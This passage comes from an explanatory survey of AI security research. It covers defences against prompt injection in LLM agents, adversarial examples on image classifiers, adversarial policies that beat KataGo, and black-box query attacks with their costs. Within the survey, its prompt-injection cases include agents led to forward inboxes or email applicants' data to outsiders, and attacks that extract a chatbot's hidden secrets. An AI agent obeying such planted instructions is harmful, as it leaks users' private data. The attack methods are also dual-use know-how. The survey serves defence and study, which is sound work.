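3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. The answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter tags it as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
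4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the recipient against a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the assistant can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. An ordinary assistant might follow it. In CaMeL, the privileged model never receives the instruction, and its program has no step that forwards the inbox. The instruction may completely mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything.

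The attacker can still make the quarantined model return his own address instead of Bob's. The earlier design left this gap, which would be serious if the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a confidential document. The tags and the policy check are meant to catch the substituted address, but the attack still succeeds if the user approves that address without looking.

### CaMeL's results and costs

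Researchers usually test these defences on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark released with 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email and making bank payments, and 629 security tests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests have confirmed the security result but often shown a larger drop in task performance.

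*AgentSys* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL when it ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. But CaMeL completed only 29.97% of ordinary tasks and used more than twice as many tokens as Progent, another defence that restricts what an agent can do. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. Both papers come from groups with competing systems, so neither comparison is fully independent.

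CaMeL performs worse than an ordinary agent partly because it has to plan further ahead. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and decide what to do next, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write a program to handle the output before anyone has seen it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add descriptions of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. They then tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.

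Their main finding is that CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and the protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. They planted a malicious instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of agents to summarize the applicants in a Slack message. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both kept to their programs. But the coordinating agent put the summary, with the malicious instruction in it, into its request to a third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

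Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested the fix on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacked tasks for each model. Without CaMeL, attackers achieved their goal in 12.9% of these tasks on average. Protecting each agent individually reduced this to 0.2%, and the separate channels reduced it to zero. The experiments ran without security policies, so they tested whether an attacker could change an agent's plan but did not test the check on recipients.

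Without CaMeL, most of the successful attacks were against two older models. Claude Fable 5 failed in 1.5% of attacked tasks and GPT-5.5 in none, so CaMeL had little to prevent for these newer models on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark more than the model's robustness, because other testers who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model they tried. The best reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks is its protection against attacks that are not yet in any benchmark.

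That protection depends on the interpreter tracking information correctly. Garby and colleagues found a gap in how it handles secrets. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a program changes it because of a secret, but not if the program leaves it unchanged because of a secret, even though the unchanged value can reveal just as much. They built a language that closes such gaps, backed by machine-checked proofs. In banking tests, an agent written in this language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

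The results also depend on what the agent does. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that run commands directly on a computer. It found no measurable reduction in successful attacks, whereas a model trained to resist prompt injection did show an improvement. The result shows that a developer can copy CaMeL's basic idea and get little protection. It doesn't refute the full design, because the simplified version kept only a fixed rule about which commands the agent could run.

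### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule that a developer can apply without building an interpreter. It lists three things an agent might be able to do:

- process untrustworthy inputs
- reach private data or sensitive systems
- change something or communicate with the outside world

Under the rule, an agent may have any two of these abilities within a session. If it needs all three and can't start a new session with an empty memory, it must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

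Meta's example is an email assistant that reads incoming messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could tell it to collect private emails and send them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by restricting any one of the assistant's three abilities. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

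An agent can sometimes switch, partway through a session, which two abilities it has. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening a company's internal systems. Malicious text from the web might still influence it, but it would have no way to send the company's data out.

The rule covers only the most serious results of prompt injection. An assistant that can't send anything may still give its user a false summary, and one with no private data may still send spam. Email from a trusted sender can also be dangerous, since criminals take over real accounts. Meta describes the rule as an addition to other security measures and cautions that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

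### Checking the output

A system can also check a model's output before anyone receives it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in April 2026 in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. They put three secrets, including an access token, into a chatbot's hidden instructions. A second language model tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round and using the replies to improve the next ones. The chatbot and the attacker both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

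The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks. They scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret it revealed and smaller amounts for other parts of the hidden instructions. The undefended chatbot revealed everything within 25 rounds. The table shows when the attacker first scored at least 0.9 against each of the other configurations in the longer test.

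| Defence | Round |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marks around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Filtering the output | Not in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Not in 500 rounds |

The output filter was ordinary program code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the hidden instructions, even if an attacker had persuaded the model to reveal them. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 further attacks on the two configurations with a filter. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the reported total may be for each configuration.

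The ninth configuration combined all the defences except the output filter. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst score was 0.1, too low for even one complete secret to have leaked. The defences that relied on the model therefore worked much better together than alone, although they didn't stop every leak.

The filter's perfect result is less impressive than it sounds because the filter blocked replies containing certain pieces of text, and the scoring system looked for pieces of the same text. The filter was therefore almost certain to stop any leak the researchers could count. If the model had spelled out a secret one letter at a time or put it into a simple code, the reply could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also did not test attacks that build up over a conversation.

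The task was also unusually easy to protect because the developer knew exactly which three secrets must not appear in the output. An agent that pays the wrong person or deletes the wrong file may produce no forbidden text. Even for protecting secrets, Deep and colleagues recommend keeping them out of the model's instructions where possible and letting separate software use them, because a model can't reveal a password it has never received.

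### What these restrictions rule out

The strictest designs are hardest to apply to the agents people most want. An assistant that handles customer complaints has to read messages from strangers, look up their accounts and issue refunds, which requires all three abilities in Meta's rule. Meta admits that some sought-after uses don't fit the rule, such as background agents where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes designs by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, who openly accept this limit and make agents safer by preventing them "from solving arbitrary tasks".

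Other tasks depend on judging untrusted content. CaMeL could ensure that a refund goes to the account on file and stays below a limit, but it can't determine whether the customer's complaint is true. A false complaint can therefore still lead to a refund, because the plan already included issuing one. The problem is worse when the plan has to come from the untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the privileged model can't write the program without reading the email, which would remove the separation that protects the user.

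Asking a person to approve each risky action makes more tasks possible, but people get tired of approving things. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain its security policies. Willison has worked on application security for twenty years and says he still finds this kind of work difficult.

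In late 2026, there was still little evidence that companies had adopted these designs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide published in August, advises companies to check whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. This advice shows that a leading developer recommends system-level controls, but not how many of its customers use them.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, could read a user's email, documents and calendar, and had a mode in which it acted without asking. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Manifold Security had found a way for another browser extension to take control of the assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but never checked that the click was real, so the other extension could fake one with six lines of code. The attacker didn't have to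 fool the language model, so a more robust model would not have stopped the attack.

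## Does robustness to one kind of attack carry over to others?

A classifier trained to withstand changes of up to eight brightness steps per pixel will eventually face an attacker who warps the picture or changes its colours instead. If resistance to small changes carries over to other attacks, small changes are good to train on, because a computer can generate and score them easily. If it doesn't, developers have to start again with each new attack.

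A model that withstands every change in a set also withstands every change in any subset, so the open question is whether it withstands attacks outside the set. It is discouraging that the digit classifier lost all its robust accuracy once attackers could alter the background, but it was one small network on an easy image dataset.

### Nineteen attacks on photographs

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a paper they later expanded with newer models, wrote nineteen attacks on photographs, eighteen of them new. Each attack is a visual effect with adjustable settings. The snow attack, for example, adds flakes to a picture, and its settings are the brightness of each flake. The attacker uses PGD to find the settings that do the most damage. If A is the effect and δ the list of settings, the altered picture is

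x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A norm still limits the attacker, but it applies to the settings of the effect rather than to the pixels, which can change a lot.

Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses eight of the attacks. They add snow, warp the picture, make parts of it blocky, overlay wood grain, coloured polygons or patterned noise, shift its colours in horizontal bars, or alter it in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The attacker has white-box access, and the developer may not train on any of the eight. The score is the average robust accuracy across the eight attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human viewers that pictures altered at this strength still showed the same thing.

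| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Small changes (l_∞, 4/255) | Eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l_∞ changes | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l_2 changes | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, trained on l_∞ changes | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, undefended | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

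Some robustness does carry over. Training ResNet-50, a standard older network, on l_∞ changes raised its score on the unseen attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%, about a quarter of its robust accuracy against small changes. The training also lowered its ordinary accuracy by more than 21 points. The gain was larger for ConvNeXt, a more modern design. An undefended version with 89 million parameters scored 9.7%, and an adversarially trained version of the same size scored 22.3%.

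Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l_2 training as the better starting point because it averaged 13.9% accuracy across eight attacks, compared with 10.0% for l_∞ training. The whole difference comes from the JPEG attack, on which the l_2-trained network got 39.7% right and the l_∞-trained one 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the two networks average 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. It is safer to conclude that l_2 training helps against JPEG changes than that it generalises better.

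The undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large has no resistance to small changes, yet it beat both hardened ResNets on the unseen attacks, which is harder to reconcile with the idea of a training ground. The best model, DINOv2, learned from a large collection of unlabeled pictures, and its developers did not train it to resist attack. Robustness to small changes correlates with robustness to unseen attacks across models, but a model can evidently resist unseen attacks fairly well without being robust to small changes.

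The average also overstates every model's robustness, because an attacker can choose whichever effect works best. DINOv2 gets only 14.2% of pictures right under the snow attack, so its accuracy is at most 14.2% against an attacker who can choose any of the eight effects. The l_∞-trained ResNet-50 gets 0.7% right when the attacker overlays polygons.

Combining methods produced some of the largest gains. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, training on l_∞ changes of 4/255 scored 37.3%. PixMix, which blends training pictures with other intricate images, scored 15.0%, and the two together scored 45.1%. Training on a thousand times as many pictures, nearly all of them artificial, scored about 51%. A method that trains against several norm limits at once also scored about 51%. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this result with a baseline of 21.4%, but their tables list networks trained on a single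 norm at 41% to 46%, so the gain is probably much smaller than 30 points.

### Training against changes that people can't see

Developers can train on a larger set that contains most of the attacks they fear, instead of hoping that robustness to a small set will carry over to others. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to do this for all changes too slight for a person to notice.

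They needed a distance that a computer can calculate and that roughly matches human vision. They used one called LPIPS, which compares how a neural network processes two pictures. The computer runs both pictures through the network and records the values that each layer produces. It rescales these values so that no layer dominates, joins them into one long list φ(x) for each picture, and takes the straight-line distance between the lists:

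d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

To check whether the distance matched human vision, the researchers showed online workers pairs of pictures for a second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average distance correlated closely (0.94) with how often people noticed a change. The 2019 experiments that found such distances unreliable used a more exacting test than comparing averages, based on the point at which people just begin to see a difference.

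Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with this distance in place of the norm. The table shows robust accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet for networks that Laidlaw and colleagues trained in different ways. In the last column, a picture counts toward accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all five attacks.

| Trained on | l_∞ | l_2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
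|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ changes | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| l_2 changes | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| JPEG changes | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% | 0.1% |
| Warping | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Recolouring | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual changes | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

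How much robustness carries over depends heavily on which attack the developer trains the model against. Training on recolouring helped only against recolouring. Training on l_2 changes helped against every attack tested, at the strengths used here, while training on l_∞ changes did little against l_2 changes.

The perceptually trained network was trained on none of the five attacks, yet it withstood all of them on 32.5% of pictures, well over twice the next best result. To explain this, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the attacks and found that changes people notice equally often can have very different l_2 or l_∞ sizes, so a norm limit large enough to cover all five attacks would be too large to train with. The LPIPS distances of these changes are much more similar, so one moderate limit covers all five attacks.

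With this method, the network's ordinary accuracy was 72.6%, against 89.1% for an undefended one, and on each attack it did worse than the network trained on that attack. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that such trade-offs between kinds of robustness appear to be fundamental, and cites work by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh on norm limits and spatial changes.

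More seriously, the network's accuracy fell to 2.4% when Laidlaw and colleagues attacked it with their own strongest method, which searches the whole perceptual set. The network had learned to resist the five familiar attacks, which lie mostly inside the set, without becoming robust to the set as a whole. Someone who invents a sixth attack might find one of the many remaining errors. The set also excludes visible changes such as stickers.

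### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. Go programs have been far stronger than the best human players for years. They learn by playing against themselves, so they already train against an opponent that is trying to win, and one might expect them to have few exploitable weaknesses.

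Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Every result below depends on the amount of search, measured in "visits" per move. With a late-2023 network, KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

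The attacker was another program that could give KataGo's network any position and read the output, but couldn't see the parameters or compute gradients. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker trained. The attacker played against it repeatedly, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

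The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. With a simple rule against passing too early, KataGo won all 1,000 games against it.

The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched version. This attacker led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

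Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges rings of stones. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The team writes on its website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that an amateur can copy the strategy too.

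The attack also worked against other programs, and it worked better when people used it than when the attacking program did. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players have used the strategy to beat both, along with FineArt and Sai. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could therefore learn an attack on an open program and use it on a closed one.

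### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. This worked against the existing attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against a patched version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested this defence after another year of training, along with two others. For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use, in case those networks were the source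 of the weakness. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why they misjudge a large ring.

New attackers beat all three.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
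| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

An attack's success can depend considerably on the amount of search. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. The new attacker in the nine-round test was nearly useless at 4,096 visits, but the last attacker from the contest itself did well even at 65,536.

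In the gift attack, which doesn't use rings, the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, predicting that it will capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input, so it had the information needed to avoid the mistake.

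The ring attacks give less reason to hope that robustness will carry over. They differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and a person who has learned to defend against one can easily defend against the others. KataGo learned to handle the rings it met in training but did not learn the general idea. After the nine rounds, it could beat all nine attackers it had trained against, but it lost to a new one whose training took less than 5% as much computation.

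*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that new attacks on the defended versions of KataGo took more computation to find than attacks on the undefended version. But this holds mainly when KataGo searches deeply. At 256 visits, the new attacker learned to beat the nine-round program sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the original KataGo.

The vision transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause of the weakness. Even without retraining, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. They mention another team's hybrid of convolutional and transformer networks, which resisted ring attacks better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable.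 *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) also tested a transformer-based network against the original attacker.

If self-play is the cause, training against a varied population of opponents might help, as Tseng and colleagues suggest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several such methods in another two-player game and finds that they generally made agents harder to exploit than an agent trained alone. However, a new opponent trained against each finished agent still learned to beat it more than half the time.

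As with KataGo, the weakness moved in a field with no human opponents. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small study, describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut the attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker trained against the retrained network found a different weak point.

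### Planning to update

If new attacks will keep coming, developers can plan how to recover from them, as Sihui Dai and co-authors propose in *Position*, a 2024 paper on resilience. They cite an earlier benchmark of defences against many kinds of attack, where the best method's accuracy was only 3.3% against the attack that hurt it most. They conclude that no single fixed model is likely to withstand every attack.

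They call a defence adversarially resilient if it meets four conditions when a new kind of attack appears:

1. The model still withstands the attacks it already knew.
2. It has some resistance to the new attack, though the developer tolerates more errors here.
3. Within a short, fixed time, an updated model withstands the new attack as well as the old ones.
4. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays high throughout.

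KataGo's nine rounds met the first condition, since each version kept beating the earlier attackers. They did not meet the second, because new variants of a known attack won most games at low search. The third condition depends on speed and is difficult to meet. For example, the official KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack in February 2024, but a new ring attack beat the May version.

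Dai and co-authors also define an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns how each new attack works, for instance from a published paper, and can generate as many examples of it as needed. In the harder problem, the defender has only the altered inputs that attackers have sent.

Both versions assume the defender knows an attack has happened. In the formal definition, the defender already has the attacker's earlier inputs, separated from everyone else's, and timing starts when the attacker acquires the new method. A real defender has to find those inputs first. That is easy in Go, where a superhuman program's loss to a weak player is clearly a failure. But a malware filter that passes a malicious file records it as harmless, and the company may not find out otherwise until the file does its damage. If the attacker needs only one success, as a ransomware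 group does, an update a week later protects other people but not the first victim.

Resilience is therefore most useful where failures are visible and each one does little harm, as with spam. Even there, a fix for one variant of an attack needs to give some protection against the next, or the defender will have to keep updating indefinitely.

### What would settle the question

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack takes much less computation than finding it. In their nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Long-run robustness depends on whether new attacks take more and more computation to find as the defender fixes more of them.

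An experiment in Go could directly test whether fixes for individual attacks add up to general robustness. A team would continue the contest for many more rounds and, at regular intervals, let outsiders train new attackers from scratch against the current program, with its search fixed at a superhuman level. The fixes would be adding up if beating the program eventually took more computation than training it had, and no amateur could beat it by hand. They would not be if, after fifty rounds, outsiders could still win most games using a few per cent of the computation spent on training the program. For photographs, the equivalent of success would be a model that was trained only on small changes but kept most of its robust accuracy against the worst attack that independent testers could design after training had ended.

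## How much protection comes from hiding the model?

The program that beat KataGo could submit any position and read the network's output, and it didn't need access to the network's parameters. Many companies keep their models on their own servers, where outsiders have at most this kind of access and can't compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD use. How much this protects a company depends on what its service returns, how many inputs it accepts from one person, and how well an attacker can imitate the model on their own computer.

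### Attacks that use scores

If a service returns a score for each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one input value at a time and recording how the score changes. But this takes two queries per value. A picture for Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, has 268,203 values, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

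Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once instead. Their attacker draws a list u of random numbers, one for each input value, and submits a pair of probes: the current picture x moved slightly along u, and the same picture moved equally far the other way. If P is the score of the class he wants and σ sets the size of the move, n such pairs give the estimate

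g ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ [ P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

Each random direction is weighted by how steeply the score rises along it. Suppose σ is 0.001 and the two probes score 0.204 and 0.200. The slope is 0.004 / 0.002 = 2, so this direction gets a weight of 2 in the sum. A direction that lowers the score gets a negative weight, and one that doesn't change it gets a weight of zero. The estimate is rough when n is small, but PGD only needs a direction that helps on the whole.

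Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 photographs, using 50 probes per estimate. They chose a wrong class at random for each photograph and allowed every value to change by up to about 13 brightness steps. The attack produced the chosen class for 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries.

The alternative is random search. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced the version that AutoAttack later included. Under an l_∞ limit of ε, it works as follows:

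1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each stripe's colour values by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set every pixel in the square either ε above or ε below its original value.
3. Submit the picture. If the right class's lead over its closest rival has shrunk, keep the square. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the model makes an error.

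On ResNet-50 with an ε of 0.05, successful attacks took an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. On Inception v3 the average was 197. More than 99% of the attacks succeeded within 10,000 queries. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures. When the researchers replaced the squares with the same number of scattered pixels, each changed in a random direction, the average on ResNet-50 rose to 401 queries. The researchers think squares work well because these networks first process a picture in small square patches.

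These counts are much lower than those of Ilyas and colleagues partly because any wrong answer was good enough. The networks were also undefended.

Random search can beat an attack that uses the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l_∞ changes and attacked it with l_2 changes of up to 2.5. Gradient-based PGD from 100 random starts reduced its robust accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 2.4%. The gradient was misleading for this network, so hiding its parameters would give it very little protection from anyone who can see its scores.

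The method isn't hard to carry out either. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) wrote a similar attack in fewer than 20 lines of code and tried it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures.

Attacks on detectors with simpler inputs may need even fewer queries. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detectors came from a published research benchmark and returned a score. The attacker didn't know which features they used but could read about the common ones in the research literature. One such feature is the share of images and links on a page that point to other websites, and a share below 15% is a sign that the page is harmless. A page with 20 such elements, ten of them external, has a share of 50%. Adding 47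 internal links that visitors can't see brings it just under 15%. Using a set of edits like this, which didn't change how the page looked or worked, the attack got past the detectors in 30 queries.

### Attacks that use only the final answer

Random search has nothing to guide it if the service returns only a label. Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced, gets around this by starting with an image that already has the label the attacker wants. To get a photograph of skiers labelled "dog", the attacker starts with a photograph of a dog and changes it in small random steps that bring it closer to the skiers, keeping only the steps that leave the label at "dog". The picture moves along the decision boundary and gradually comes to look like the skiers. Most of the steps are guesses, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that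 a good result can take up to hundreds of thousands of them.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) reduces the guessing by estimating which way the boundary faces. Each round has three steps:

1. Search along the line between the current picture and the original, halving the interval each time, to find the point where the label changes.
2. Submit random probes around that point. Average their directions, counting a direction as positive if the model still makes the error and as negative if it doesn't. The average points roughly straight into the region of errors.
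3. Take a step in that direction.

The third step moves away from the boundary, which lets the next search reach it at a point nearer the original. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that, with the same number of queries, HopSkipJump did better than Boundary Attack against several defended digit classifiers.

According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the method to classifiers that answer partly at random, the number of probes grows with the square root of the round number. If the first round uses 100, the twenty-fifth uses 500, and the first 25 rounds use about 8,600 in total, not counting the queries for the searches. The attacker can stop at any time, because he always has a picture that fools the model and more queries only make the change smaller.

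Later work has found attacks that need even fewer queries. *Triangle Attack* (2021) doesn't repeatedly return to the model's decision boundary, and its success rate fell when the researchers added a search for the boundary.

### What the queries cost

Ilyas and colleagues attacked the same network with three levels of access, so their results give a rough estimate of how much protection comes from hiding the scores. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, after the first 2,500 free queries. The last column of the table shows the cost of each attack at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, ignoring the free ones.

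| What the attacker sees | Attack success rate (share of pictures) | Median queries | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Limiting a service to one query a second would also slow the attacker down. The median attack would take a little over three hours if the service returned full scores and 31 days if it returned only labels.

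Hiding the scores therefore made this attack more than 200 times as expensive, but much of the increase came from the method Ilyas and colleagues used. They replaced each probe's missing score with a count of how many of 50 slightly noisy copies received the label the attacker wanted. Each gradient estimate used 50 probes and so took 2,500 queries. HopSkipJump uses every answer directly, and the probes for its first 25 rounds would cost about $21 at the same fee. The two methods measure success differently, so the prices aren't strictly comparable, but a company that hides its scores today should expect less protection than the table suggests.

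Commercial services have proved affordable to attack. Ilyas and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers as a dog with 91% confidence, although the service returned scores for only some classes and published no full list of its classes. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one of their examples took about 20,000 queries, which would cost $48 at Clarifai's rate.

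### Attacks that need no queries

Without queries, the attacker has to rely on a transfer attack from a substitute model. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, follow earlier work by Sanghyun Hong and co-authors in tracing transfer to similar gradients. If the target's gradient is g and the attacker takes a step of length ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

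ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the attacker loses nothing by using a substitute. At a cosine of 0.2 he gets a fifth of the effect and may need a change five times as large. That is still far better than guessing. Two random directions in a CIFAR-10 picture typically have a cosine of about 0.02, because there are 3,072 values to disagree on.

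Two models that learn the same task from similar data tend to pick up similar clues, which may be why their gradients agree. This would also explain why transfer weakens when the models differ, as Alecci and colleagues found when they varied the data, the architecture and the class balance. Architecture mattered most: all the attacks did better when attacker and defender used the same one, and nearly failed when the architectures differed. The most successful attack, which searches for changes that still work when the picture shifts slightly, succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases on the task of telling men from women.

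Class imbalance in the target's training data made it easier to disguise a member of the rarer class. When the target had trained on four pictures of women for every picture of a man, the attacker could nearly always make a man pass as a woman, whatever the class balance in his substitute model's training data. Making a woman pass as a man was very difficult. Alecci and colleagues point out that in security the rarer class is often the malicious one, although their own evidence comes from photographs.

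The task also affects how well attacks transfer. The attacks transferred poorly between models that told bicycles from motorcycles almost perfectly, and well between the less accurate models that sorted men from women. The researchers also tried six edits that need no model, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. In about a quarter of the comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed, these edits did better than the attacks prepared on a substitute model. Both kinds of attack could degrade the picture considerably, so a strict limit on the changes does not explain the poor transfer.

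An attack transferred to another model is less likely to produce a particular wrong answer than any wrong answer at all. Ilyas and colleagues cite an experiment by Yanpei Liu and co-authors, who prepared pictures using several public ImageNet networks at once and sent them to Clarifai. Only 18% produced the chosen error. That rate may be enough for an attacker with a thousand pictures to choose from, but probably not for one who needs a specific picture to work.

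### Copying a model through its answers

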